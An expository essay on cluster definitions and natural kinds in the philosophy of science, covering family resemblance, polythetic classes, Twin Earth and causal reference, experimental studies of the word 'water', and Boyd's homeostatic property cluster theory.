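# Cluster concepts and natural-kind terms in science

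## What is a cluster definition, and how does it differ from a strict one?

A definition gives the conditions under which a word applies to a thing. A strict definition, the usual kind in textbooks, lists a few properties, and the word applies to exactly the things that have all of them. Philosophers call such properties necessary and sufficient conditions. A cluster definition also lists properties, but an instance needs only many of them and doesn't need any particular one. Biologists, psychiatrists and astronomers have all argued over which kind of definition their terms should have, and philosophers of science have argued over whether a group with no common defining property can be a real division in nature.

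### Strict definitions

A triangle is a closed plane figure with three straight sides. Each part of that definition is necessary, since three lines that don't join up don't make a triangle, and neither does a closed figure with four sides. Together the parts are also sufficient, since any figure that has them all is a triangle, whatever its size or colour. The psychologists Smith and Medin (1981) treat the square the same way in *Categories and Concepts*, with four features: a closed figure, four sides, equal sides and equal angles. The definition would include every rhombus without the equal angles and every rectangle without the equal sides.

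The strict definition of a triangle leaves no borderline cases among ideal figures. It is also short, because it doesn't need to include properties that geometers can prove from it and Euclid's axioms, such as the fact that the angles add up to 180 degrees.

### Games and family resemblance

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that ordinary words have strict definitions. In *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death, he asked what all games have in common, and told his readers to look before assuming that there must be something. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win or lose, and patience has only one player, so not all games involve winning or competition. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has little else in common with chess or tennis. Wittgenstein found a network of overlapping similarities among games, which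 he called family resemblances because build, eye colour, gait and temperament overlap among relatives in the same way. He compared the concept to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres although no single fibre runs its whole length.

At least two patterns fit that description. In a chain, one thing has the properties ABCD, the next has BCDE, the next CDEF, and by EFGH the chain has reached something that shares no properties with the first. In a closed pool, the properties all come from one fixed list. Four things might have ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD, so that any two of them share two properties. A chain has no natural stopping point, and with enough links it could connect a game to almost anything. Wittgenstein accepted this because he thought people could draw a boundary around "game" if they needed one, and the word had worked perfectly well without it. A scientist deciding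 which specimens to count has more need of a boundary, and scientific cluster definitions mostly use a pool.

The phrase "family resemblance" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Hans Sluga has pointed out that it mixes the vocabulary of kinship, which is about descent and causal connection, with the vocabulary of similarity. Cousins look alike because they share grandparents, but games don't resemble each other through common descent. The difference matters in science because a common cause gives some reason to expect the likeness to hold in the next case too. Richard Boyd built a theory of natural kinds on that idea.

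Wittgenstein gave no data for his observation about language. In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Mervis had 400 students list the attributes of 120 everyday items, twenty from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. No category had more than one attribute common to all twenty of its items. Items whose attributes were more common among the other items in their category had been rated better examples of it, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. Psychologists call the clearest examples of a category its prototypes. A chair is close to the prototype of furniture, unlike a telephone.

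### Polythetic classes

Naturalists had met the same pattern long before. William Whewell, the Victorian philosopher and historian of science, held that a natural group has a type at its centre, an example that strongly shows all the group's leading characters. In an aphorism reprinted in *Typology and Natural Classification* (2006), he described such a group as "determined, not by a boundary without, but by a central point within". Ward, in *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds*, argues that Whewell had a full cluster theory of kinds more than a century before the late twentieth-century philosophers usually credited with it.

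Morton Beckner, a philosopher of biology, turned the pattern into a definition in *The Biological Way of Thought* (1959). He started from a list of properties, G, and a collection of individuals. In the passage that Hjørland (2006), in *Monothetic / polythetic classification*, quotes, Beckner sets three conditions on the collection:

1. Each individual has a large but unspecified number of the properties in G.
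2. Each property in G occurs in a large number of the individuals.
3. No property in G occurs in all of them.

Taxonomists now call a class of this sort polythetic, and a class with a strict definition monothetic. The table shows a small polythetic class, modeled on a figure in *Emerging Issues in Virus Taxonomy* (2004). A plus sign means that the member has the property.

| Member | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Property 5 |
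|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | + | + | + | + |
| B | + | – | + | + | + |
| C | + | + | – | + | + |
| D | + | + | + | – | + |
| E | + | + | + | + | – |

Each of the five members has four of the five properties and lacks a different one. Any two members share three properties, so they are plainly alike. But a definition that required even one of the five properties would exclude a member of the class.

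Open Measure's *Fully Polythetic Class (Dictionary Entry)* reproduces a passage in which the sociologist Kenneth Bailey calls a class polythetic if it meets only the first two of Beckner's conditions, and fully polythetic if, in addition, no property on the list belongs to every member. The looser usage is more practical because members of nearly any group have something in common, even if outsiders share it too. In the study by Rosch and Mervis, the only attribute all the fruits shared was that people eat them, which is also true of vegetables. Virologists adopted the word "polythetic" for their official definition of a virus species in 1991.

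### Why "at least three of five" is still a strict condition

A polythetic class has a necessary and sufficient condition once somebody fixes how many of the properties a member must have. Suppose a word applies to exactly those things that have at least three of five listed properties. Having at least three of the five is then necessary and sufficient for the word to apply, even though no single property is necessary.

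The rule can also be stated without counting. There are ten ways to choose three properties from five, and the word applies to anything that has all the properties in at least one of those ten sets. *The Disjunctive Theory of Art* (Longworth and Scarantino, 2010) restates the philosopher Berys Gaut's cluster account of art in this way, as a disjunction, or "either this or that" list, of minimally sufficient conditions. Each condition is a set of properties that is enough for something to be art, but would not be enough if any one property were removed.

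A counting rule answers part of an objection that J. P. Sutcliffe pressed in the 1990s. As Hjørland reports it, Sutcliffe held that if the members of a "polythetic class" have no property in common, then "class" and "member" lose their meaning, nobody can make categorical distinctions between things, and the whole theory is incoherent. The rule supplies a common property, since every member has at least three of the listed properties. But it doesn't help Beckner's own wording, which leaves the number "unspecified". Under that wording, two taxonomists could accept the same list of five properties and disagree forever about a specimen with two of them, without either being mistaken.

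Wittgenstein anticipated the claim that the disjunction of all the common properties is itself something common, and he replied, "Now you are only playing with words." The claim is logically correct, but his complaint is better read as one about explanation, because an "either/or" list doesn't explain why the things on it should resemble each other.

Definitions, then, differ in how they use their lists of properties. Some require every property. Others count or weight the properties and set a threshold. Still others leave the list open, so that research can add or remove properties without changing what the word refers to.

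A definition that requires all five properties is a counting rule with a threshold of five. Weighting the properties gives rules between strict definitions and simple counts. If property 1 is worth three points, the other four are worth one point each, and the threshold is four, a thing qualifies with property 1 and at least one other, or with the four others alone. If property 1 is instead worth five points and the threshold is five, property 1 settles every case by itself, so the weighted rule has become a strict definition with a single condition.

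An open list does not fit on this scale because part of its formula has yet to be discovered, so nobody can write it out. Something besides the list therefore has to fix what the word refers to. This could be a set of agreed specimens or, in Boyd's theory, the causes that make the properties occur together. As a result, no rule can settle some disputes about membership until the research is done, and perhaps not even then.

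### Natural kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains a natural kind roughly as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests of the people doing the sorting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives "footwear under $100" as a contrasting example, a category with sharp boundaries that reflects a shopper's budget. "Natural" describes the grouping, not its members, so elements made in a laboratory can form natural kinds. Essentialists hold that every natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership. Many add that nature leaves gaps between kinds: no atom comes between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. On the essentialist view, a mature science ought to arrive at strict definitions. Cluster theorists require only that members share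 enough properties, for some reason other than chance, and they allow blurred boundaries.

### Projectible properties

Essentialists and cluster theorists agree that a natural kind should support reliable inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Properties and categories that do this are called projectible. Gardeners who have grown some sunflowers, for example, can expect the next one to grow best in full sun and moist, well-drained soil. Not every category is projectible. John Stuart Mill remarked that white objects do not form a natural kind, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point with "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Knowing that something is round and green tells you very little else about it.

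It is hard to say what makes a category projectible. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a thing is grue if it is green and first observed before 2050, or blue and first observed later. Every emerald on record is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support both the prediction that emeralds first observed after 2050 will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Goodman answered that "green" has a long record of successful use and "grue" has none. W. V. Quine answered that projectible words name kinds, which are sets of similar things, and that natural selection has shaped the human sense of similarity so that it mostly works. Quine knew that this answer depends heavily on similarity.

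### An invented example

An invented example illustrates the possible benefit of a counting rule. Suppose each of five properties occurs in 80% of a group's members and in 10% of non-members. The properties are independent among members and among non-members, so a member with property 1 is no more likely than any other member to have property 2. A definition could set its threshold anywhere from one property to five.

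| Threshold | Share of members it catches | Share of non-members it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 99.97% | 41% |
| at least 2 | 99% | 8% |
| at least 3 | 94% | 0.9% |
| at least 4 | 74% | 0.05% |
| all 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

Requiring all five properties catches only a third of the members, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. Each property is typical of the group, but the longer the list, the more likely a member is to lack at least one property on it. Requiring at least three of the five catches 94% of members and lets in fewer than one non-member in a hundred.

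The same numbers also illustrate projection. Suppose that members and non-members are equally common. Before anyone examines a thing, the chance that it has property 4 is 45%, halfway between 80% and 10%. Finding that it has properties 1, 2 and 3 multiplies the odds of membership by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, because each property is eight times as common among members as among non-members. The thing is then almost certainly a member, and the chance that it has property 4 rises to about 80%. Because the properties are independent within each group, the first three are evidence for property 4 only because they are evidence of membership.

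Saying that a rule catches 94% of members assumes that something other than the rule determines who the members are. If "three of five" were itself the definition, it would catch all of them by stipulation. In the example, the list is a test for a group that has some other basis, much as a doctor uses symptoms to detect an infection, and the test can be wrong about a particular case.

### Kinds as dense regions

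If 1 stands for a property that a thing has and 0 for one that it lacks, each thing in the example sits at one of the 32 corners of a five-dimensional cube. Members are concentrated around the corner with five ones, and non-members around the corner with five zeros. About 33% of members sit at the all-ones corner, and another 41% are one step away because they lack one property. A definition that requires all five properties accepts only the all-ones corner, while the three-of-five rule accepts the half of the corners nearest to it, dividing the cube between the two groups.

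Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and reasoning, described the general version of this idea in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008). Imagine a space with an axis for every characteristic an object could have, such as mass, volume, colour and each position in its DNA, so that each object is a point. Robins form a tight cluster, with sparrows and canaries close by, eagles and falcons a little further away, and penguins and ostriches further still. On this view, a kind is a region where points are dense, surrounded by emptier space, and a definition only needs to direct a listener to the right region. "Feathered flying things" does that for birds, even though penguins can't fly.

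Prototypes lie near the middle of a cluster, where members have the most in common. Rosch and Mervis found that the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. They suggest that people believe a category's members share a common essence because they think mainly of the typical ones. People who hear "vehicle," for example, think of cars and trucks, which have a lot in common, and overlook less typical vehicles such as elevators.

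The picture needs a measure of distance, and for the birds Yudkowsky uses one that follows perceived human similarity as closely as possible. Other axes, or other scales on the same axes, would put the crowds in other places, so Quine's difficulty about similarity applies to the geometrical picture too. Things in the world may also fail to crowd together. If the non-members in the invented example had each property 60% of the time instead of 10%, the three-of-five rule would still catch 94% of the members, but it would also let in 68% of the non-members. Finding three properties would then raise the chance of a fourth only from 70% to 74%.

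## Do words such as "water" and "gold" need definitions?

People used the word "gold" for thousands of years before anyone knew that every gold atom has 79 protons. Either they had some other definition, or the word worked without one. To decide, it helps to separate two questions that writers often confuse: what determines which things a word applies to, and what those things have in common. For "triangle", both questions have the same answer: three straight sides. But suppose a doctor uses "ward 3 fever" to name whatever illness the patients in ward 3 have. The ward determines which illness the name applies to, but it isn't part of the illness, and people who have never been near the hospital might have ward 3 fever too. What the patients have in common, perhaps a bacterium, could take years to find.

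### Clusters of descriptions

On a view that goes back to the logicians Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name is shorthand for a description, so that "Aristotle" means something like "the teacher of Alexander the Great". But historians could discover that Aristotle never taught Alexander, and if the description gave the meaning of the name, their discovery would be a contradiction. The American philosopher John Searle addressed this problem in his 1958 essay *Proper Names* by proposing that speakers associate many descriptions with a name, which refers to the person who fits enough of them. Any one of the descriptions may turn out to be false, but not all of them. Searle left "enough" vague on purpose, so that people could use a name without first agreeing on which facts about its bearer matter most.

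The idea extends easily to kind words. "Gold" would have a cluster definition based on what speakers believe, applying to whatever has enough of the features they associate with gold, such as being yellow, heavy, easy to hammer into sheets and unaffected by most acids.

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, applied a similar idea to physics in *The Analytic and the Synthetic* (1962). Before Einstein, physicists took kinetic energy to be ½mv², half the mass times the square of the velocity, and might have called this true by definition. In relativity the formula is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light. At an airliner's speed the two formulas agree to within one part in a trillion. At a tenth of the speed of light the relativistic formula gives about 0.75% more energy, and at nine-tenths it gives more than three times as much.

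Physicists treated the new formula as a correction about kinetic energy, and didn't conclude that Newton's followers had been talking about something else. Putnam's explanation was that "energy" is a law-cluster concept. Many laws, such as the conservation of energy and the laws relating energy to work and heat, jointly give it its identity. Physicists can give up any one of them, even one they had used as a definition, and still be talking about energy. "Bachelor" is different, because the only exceptionless generalisation about bachelors is that they are unmarried men. Mueller (2012), in *Putnam versus Quine on Revisability and the Analytic–Synthetic Distinction*, compares this argument with W. V. Quine's more sweeping attack on the idea that some statements are true by meaning alone. Putnam kept that idea for words like "bachelor", but thought it mattered little in science.

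The law-cluster account explains how a scientific term can remain in use after scientists abandon its textbook definition. But Putnam didn't say how many laws could fail at once, and on his account a concept's identity still depended on the laws that physicists accept.

### Stripeless tigers, fool's gold and Twin Earth

Saul Kripke attacked the cluster theory of names in lectures at Princeton in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that an unknown man named Schmidt had really found the proof and that Gödel had stolen the manuscript. If a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's descriptions, people who say "Gödel" would be talking about Schmidt, which seems absurd. Weighting the descriptions doesn't help a speaker who has only one. Kripke suggested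 instead that someone names a thing and the name passes from speaker to speaker. It still refers to that thing, whatever later speakers believe about it.

Kripke and Putnam made the same case about kind words, though some of their examples are stronger than others. A tiger without stripes is still a tiger, which refutes a strict definition that requires stripes but is compatible with a cluster definition. Fool's gold, the mineral iron pyrite, is a little more awkward for the cluster theorist. It is yellow and shiny and occurs in some of the same rocks as gold, so it fits much of an inexperienced prospector's description of gold, but it isn't gold even if the prospector can't tell the difference. The cluster theorist can reply that the prospector's description was too short, since pyrite shatters under a hammer and is only about a quarter as dense as gold.

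That reply fails in two cases that Kripke imagined. Explorers might find animals that look exactly like tigers but have the internal structure of reptiles. Kripke thought these would not be tigers, however well they fitted the description. Zoologists might also discover that real tigers have none of the features by which people first identified them, perhaps because of a systematic illusion. They would have learned something surprising about tigers, and nobody would say that tigers had never existed.

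The best-known case of this sort is Twin Earth. Putnam (1973) imagined a distant planet much like Earth where the lakes and rivers hold a liquid with a long and complicated formula, abbreviated to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report home that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

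In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) moved the story back to 1750, before chemists on either planet knew what their liquid was made of. A speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could then have had the same beliefs about "water", including the same list of descriptions, while one was talking about H2O and the other about XYZ. The two men could not be exact duplicates, since human bodies are mostly water, but Putnam had other examples. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still applied to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

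According to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), arguments like these led many philosophers to abandon description theories for causal-historical ones, on which a word refers through its connection to things in the world. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, calls the approach externalist, because what a competent speaker's word refers to can depend partly on facts the speaker has no grasp of.

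### Tying a word to samples

Putnam's account of how this works for a word like "water" has several steps:

1. Somebody points at some liquid, in a glass or a river, and calls it "water".
2. The word now applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples.
3. Nobody needs to know yet what being the same liquid consists in.
4. Researchers study the samples, look for what explains their common behaviour, and discard a few as mistakes.
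5. They find that the samples consist of H2O. The word has therefore applied to H2O since step 1, and a traveller who called XYZ "water" in 1750 made a mistake that no one could then have detected.

In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam says that establishing whether two things are the same liquid may take an indeterminate amount of scientific investigation. He adds that if a glass the speaker took to hold water turns out to hold gin, the speaker never meant "water" to cover its contents, and a fallback condition applies. Sometimes the samples belong to more than one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people call two distinct minerals "jade", so "the same mineral as these" doesn't pick out a single mineral.

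If this account is right, a science can begin without defining its terms. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier argued in the 1780s that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and the English chemist Joseph Priestley never accepted this. If each man's theory had defined what he meant by "water", they might not have been disagreeing at all. Because both were talking about the liquid in rivers and rain, one of them could be wrong. The definition "water is H2O" resulted from the dispute, so it could not have been a condition for entering it.

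Yet the sample account appears to lead back to essences. All water, and nothing else, seems to be H2O, so being H2O looks like a strict definition, a necessary and sufficient condition that chemists discover instead of one that speakers already know. Kripke drew that conclusion and held that water could not have been anything but H2O.

### From samples to an essence

An argument that starts from pointing at samples needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about essence. Haukioja sets out the reasoning in steps that come from the philosopher Nathan Salmon. The first premise is that water is whatever is the same substance as this sample. The second is that this sample has the chemical structure H2O. The third is that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. It follows that, necessarily, every sample of water has the structure H2O. The first premise comes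 from the theory of reference and the second from laboratory work. The third is a separate claim about what substances are, and most defenders of the causal theory accept that the argument needs some claim of that kind.

Philosophers disagree about how much the sample account depends on that extra claim. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that if Putnam gives up essences, as he later wished to do, he can't support his own verdict that XYZ isn't water. Häggqvist and Wikforss have argued that the whole approach depends on microscopic essences that philosophers of science widely reject, and Raatikainen (2021), in *Natural kind terms again*, replies that the theory is in better shape than they suppose. The sample account does need some relation of sameness, since without one a sample wouldn't show anyone how to apply the word to new cases. But that relation needn't be shared microscopic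 structure for every kind of thing. Structure is a good candidate for chemical compounds, while for tigers the relation could be descent.

A related difficulty arises at step 1. A gold ring is a sample of gold, but it is also a sample of metal, of jewellery and of yellow things. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the ring can give the word its reference only as a sample of some particular kind. Pointing at a nugget as well rules out jewellery, and pointing at copper and saying "not that" rules out metal in general, but pointing cannot rule out every alternative. Natural gold consists of a single isotope, gold-197, so every sample that anyone pointed at before the twentieth century was also a sample of gold-197. The samples therefore did not settle whether "gold" covers the other isotopes that physicists later made. Chemists settled this when they chose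 to define elements by the number of protons.

The usual answer is that the person doing the naming must have some description in mind, such as "this metal" or "this liquid". That brings back part of the description theory, though much less than Searle had in mind, since the speaker has to know what sort of thing is being named but can be wrong or ignorant about its features. Another answer, temporal externalism, is that later events can help determine what a word referred to earlier. On this view, the chemists' choice fixed what eighteenth-century goldsmiths had been talking about.

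The samples leave open whether heavy water is water. Heavy water is D2O, in which the hydrogen atoms are deuterium, an isotope with an extra neutron. It freezes at 3.8 °C, and mammals that drink little else eventually die. In ordinary water, about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium. In *Is H20 a Liquid* (2023), the philosopher Scott Soames notes that people often count D2O as a kind of water, and that samples of "pure" water seem to be mixtures that are overwhelmingly H2O. The formula H2O doesn't settle the matter, because chemists can use H for hydrogen in general or only for its lightest isotope.

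Even without deuterium, liquid water isn't simply a collection of H2O molecules. A single molecule isn't liquid and has no boiling point. In the liquid, hydrogen bonds link neighbouring molecules in a constantly changing network, and at room temperature about two molecules in every billion are split into ions at any moment. These ions let pure water conduct a little electricity. Having the right atoms in the right proportions isn't enough either, since a flask of two parts hydrogen gas to one part oxygen gas contains no water.

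A chemist can answer these points by defining water more carefully, as the substance that forms when H2O molecules gather and interact, including the ions they produce. That is still a strict definition, but it is no longer obvious that a drinker, a plumber and a chemist have all been using the word with that meaning. Michael Weisberg points out in *Water is not H2O* that the philosophers' argument assumes that the everyday and chemical kinds coincide. River water, salt water and tap water are all mixtures, so a definition also needs a limit on how much of other substances water may contain.

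### How people use the word "water"

The psychologist Barbara Malt tested whether that limit explains everyday usage. Her paper, also called *Water Is Not H2O* (1994), reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates. Students judged how much H2O various liquids contain, some that people call water and some that they don't. If the amount of H2O decides what counts as water, the liquids called water should be judged to contain more of it than the others. But the students judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water only 83%. A liquid's use, location and source also seemed to matter. Malt found signs of a stricter sense of "water" that corresponds to H2O, alongside a more general one that covers mixtures.

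The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea and coffee are water, and that people call them something else because they care about the other ingredients. If so, H2O could still be the essence of water, but only if people would agree, if pressed, that a cup of coffee is a cup of water with impurities.

Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated Malt's study in Italy with chemists as well as laypeople. About 45 people from each group estimated the H2O in either waters or non-waters. Laypeople's averages were 69% for the waters and 51% for the non-waters, and the chemists' were 96% and 68%. Even the chemists' estimates overlapped, with some non-waters as high as 96% and some waters as low as 85%. In other groups of 20 to 26 people, how typical a water seemed correlated strongly with how central it is to human life (0.87 for laypeople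 and 0.80 for chemists). Adding estimates of H2O did not significantly improve predictions of typicality for laypeople and improved them only a little for chemists.

The chemists were as willing as laypeople to accept that liquids such as river water are types of water, but more willing to accept that these liquids are "only partly water". They seem to use both senses that Malt described and to switch to the strict sense when a question is about composition.

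None of these liquids separates appearance from structure as cleanly as XYZ does. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), put Twin Earth cases to 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read about a substance or animal whose inner structure differed from that of gold, tigers or water. It had the familiar appearance in only half of the stories. People then chose between three statements: that it is a member of the kind, that it isn't, or that it is in one sense but isn't in a deeper sense.

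| Case | Both, in different senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Looks like a tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Looks like water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Doesn't look like gold | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Doesn't look like a tiger | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Doesn't look like water | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of those who read about the water-like liquid gave Putnam's answer. In a follow-up, 182 people rated the two halves of the compromise separately on a scale from 1 to 7. When the thing had the familiar appearance, people on average agreed only weakly with each half, giving 4.7 for "in a sense it is" and 4.4 for "in a sense it isn't", just above the midpoint of 4. Some people may have chosen the compromise because they were unsure.

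Context also affected the answers. In another experiment with 456 people, Tobia and colleagues told some that a university had to provide students with water for a science test, and told others that a town required approval for home pools of water. People were more willing to call XYZ "water" under the town's rule. The same pattern appeared with genetically modified salmon, both among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon had already proposed in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016) that kind words switch between a reading based on history and one based on descriptions, depending on the conversation.

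Other experiments point to a different explanation. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2021), in *Reports from Twin Earth*, concluded that both deep structure and appearance determine what kind words refer to, and that people's judgments vary by degree with how closely a new sample resembles familiar ones. This is nearer to a single weighted list of criteria than to two senses. Haukioja, Toorman, Baggio and Jylkkä then tested the two-sense view directly in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023). They gave 600 people scenarios about samples with the familiar appearance but a different deep structure, and asked three types of question to find out whether people counted the sample as a member of the kind. The results didn't fit the two-sense view, but were consistent with the view that underlying essence is the only criterion.

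The dispute is therefore still open, and some of it probably comes from how experimenters word their questions. Answers also vary between populations. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a study by Machery and colleagues of participants from ten countries. In a Twin Earth case about water, Indians and Indonesians based their answers on chemical structure less often than Americans did, and more educated people did so more often than less educated people. Still, these studies give little support to a theory on which appearance alone determines what such words apply to, since only about one in five of Tobia's participants said without qualification that the XYZ liquid was water.

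Everyday usage matters less to a science than to a theory of ordinary language. Chemists can agree to use "water" for one substance and "aqueous solution" for the mixtures, whatever people call the liquid in a swimming pool.

### Samples of a cluster

In the sample account, step 5 need not end in a formula. Suppose people fix what "tiger" refers to by pointing at tigers, and zoologists then find no single trait that every tiger has and every other animal lacks. They might still find that stripes, size, teeth and hunting habits tend to occur together because tigers inherit them from common ancestors and breed with one another. "The same kind of animal as these" would then pick out animals whose likeness has the same causes. A stripeless tiger would qualify, but Kripke's reptile would not, because the reptile's resemblance to tigers has some other cause.

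The arguments of Kripke and Putnam thus count against the idea that a cluster of beliefs in speakers' minds fixes what a word applies to, but not against the idea that the things themselves share a cluster of properties, which speakers may know little about. Two chemical samples, such as samples of water, either have the same formula or they don't, at least once chemists have agreed about isotopes and impurities, but animals can share causes and traits to a greater or lesser degree. Tying a word to samples of a cluster therefore leaves borderline cases that pointing to more samples won't remove.

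The doctor who named ward 3 fever is in the same position. The fever might turn out to be one infection, two infections with similar symptoms, or a set of symptoms that occur together because of several causes. Doctors can use the name equally well in all three cases, and they don't have to decide whether to keep it, split it or drop it until somebody finds out which case it is.

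## What makes some clusters of properties natural kinds?

Suppose the patients in ward 3 all have a fever, a rash and swollen glands, and they all wear blue gowns and eat lunch at noon. These features occur together, so a list of them gives the doctor no reason to treat the rash differently from the gown. But if a farmer fifty miles away caught the same illness, a doctor would look for the rash and wouldn't expect a blue gown. An infection causes the fever, rash and swollen glands, while the gowns and lunches are due to hospital routine, which has no effect on the farmer.

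Richard Boyd built his theory of natural kinds on this difference. Physiologists use "homeostasis" for the processes that keep a body's temperature or blood sugar within narrow limits. Boyd borrowed the word for whatever keeps a set of properties together, and called the resulting kinds homeostatic property cluster (HPC) kinds. He worked on the idea from the late 1980s and stated it most fully in *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999). In *Scientific kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) describe the theory as becoming the received view of natural kinds in the philosophy of science, but object that it neglects many of the kinds scientists use.

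### Boyd's conditions

Boyd described HPC kinds in a series of numbered clauses. In plain words, the main ones are these:

1. Certain properties occur together in many cases. This is a fact about the world and not a matter of logic, since an animal could have stripes without having retractable claws.
2. Causes keep the properties together. Some of the properties may help to bring about the others, an underlying process may maintain them all, or both may happen.
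3. When many of the properties are present together, along with the causes behind them, they have effects that matter to a science or in practice.
4. Researchers have to find out which properties and causes belong in the definition, and how much each one counts. They can't do it by analysing what speakers mean by the word.
5. A member can lack some of the properties, and some of the causes can be missing or fail to work.
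6. In some of those cases nothing settles whether the thing is a member, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts and all the true theories.
7. No much sharper word could replace the existing one and still name a natural kind.
8. The cluster can change over time, or vary from place to place, and still be the same cluster.

The Stanford Encyclopedia uses human height to illustrate the causes that keep properties clustered. Very few people are taller than 2.5 metres. Children inherit their build from parents who are nearly all shorter than that, and the rare person who grows much taller, because of a mutation or an overactive pituitary gland, usually has serious illnesses and is less likely to have children, so exceptions don't accumulate. The same article describes giant worms that live beside hot vents on the ocean floor. They have no digestive tract, and live on what bacteria inside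 them make from hydrogen sulphide. In these worms the properties support one another. The worm needs the bacteria because it has no gut, and the bacteria depend on the worm to supply them with sulphide, so a worm that lost either the bacteria or its means of supplying them would starve.

Because of these processes, members of a kind usually share the properties in its cluster, though no single property is required. The processes also explain how a cluster can change. In the nineteenth century the peppered moths around Manchester went from mostly pale to mostly dark as soot blackened the trees, and pale moths became common again after the air got cleaner. A definition of the species that required pale wings would have excluded most of these moths for several decades. Boyd instead treated a cluster as something with a history, so the moths' typical colour could change while the species stayed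 the same.

Because the causes are part of the definition, not just evidence for it, a thing can fall short by having the properties without the causes, like Kripke's reptile, or the causes without some of the properties, like a stripeless tiger. Boyd gave no formula for weighing one shortfall against the other. He thought the right weights differ from kind to kind, and that scientists have to work them out from their theories. This makes his account flexible, but it also means that two biologists could accept all eight conditions and still disagree about whether a given group of animals meets them.

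### Categories that fit causes

Boyd argued that causes matter to classification because people can find true generalisations only if their categories fit the causes that make those generalisations true. He called this the accommodation thesis. His example is the flame test. Sodium salts turn a flame yellow, and someone who has tested a few can safely predict the colour for the rest. The prediction works because heat raises the outermost electron of a sodium atom to a higher energy level, and the atom gives off yellow light when the electron falls back. This happens whether the sodium came from a chloride, a carbonate or a nitrate.

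Now suppose someone tests table salt, baking soda and washing soda, sees three yellow flames, and concludes that white household powders give yellow flames. The evidence is the same, but the generalisation is false, because potassium chloride, a white powder sold as a salt substitute, gives a lilac flame. More tests of the same three powders would not reveal the mistake. The category was wrong because being a white household powder has nothing to do with the colour of the flame.

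Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, traced the problem to John Locke. Locke thought that nature makes things alike, but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". He also thought that a substance's observable qualities depend on the arrangement of particles too small to see. Boyd pointed out that together these views make chemistry hopeless. If the boundaries of a kind are arbitrary, nobody has any reason to think that the next sample has the same inner structure as the last, and so no reason to expect it to behave the same way. Even a guess about the next sample needs a category whose boundaries don't depend on human choice alone.

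The chemist with the yellow flames also has to decide which rival explanations to test. The colour might come from the wire that holds the sample, so she heats the bare wire. She doesn't check whether sodium salts burn yellow only on weekdays. She chooses based on what she already knows about flames, metals and contamination, and new findings could change her mind. Boyd concluded that every judgment about what is projectible depends on earlier knowledge of the world. No general rule of induction can replace that knowledge, and neither can statistics, because a statistician still has to choose which variables to measure.

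As a scientific realist, Boyd held that successful theories are approximately true even about things nobody can observe. He thought realism best explained why background theories guide scientists so well, but he did not base his account of kinds on realism. An empiricist who avoids claims about the unobservable can say instead that scientists have learned by experience which sorts of induction tend to work. On either view, categories must fit the causal structure of the world to be useful for prediction and explanation.

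The argument also limits how far a definition needs to follow nature. Scientists use "gene" to explain and predict, so Boyd expected its definition to contain very little convention, whereas the definition of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary. Some definitions mix the two. Being legally married in New York State involves consent, a psychological notion that people use to explain behaviour, but also rules about which members of the clergy can perform the ceremony. How far a word names a natural kind therefore depends partly on what people use it for, and a category can suit one field but not another. "Predator" helps ecologists predict how animal populations will rise and fall, but it would be a poor category for an anatomist, because spiders, sharks and owls have so little anatomy in common.

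### What a kind does, and how it does it

Boyd distinguished two sorts of definition that a science can give for the same kind. A programmatic definition states the role the kind plays in the science's predictions and explanations. An explanatory definition states what the members have in common that enables the kind to play that role.

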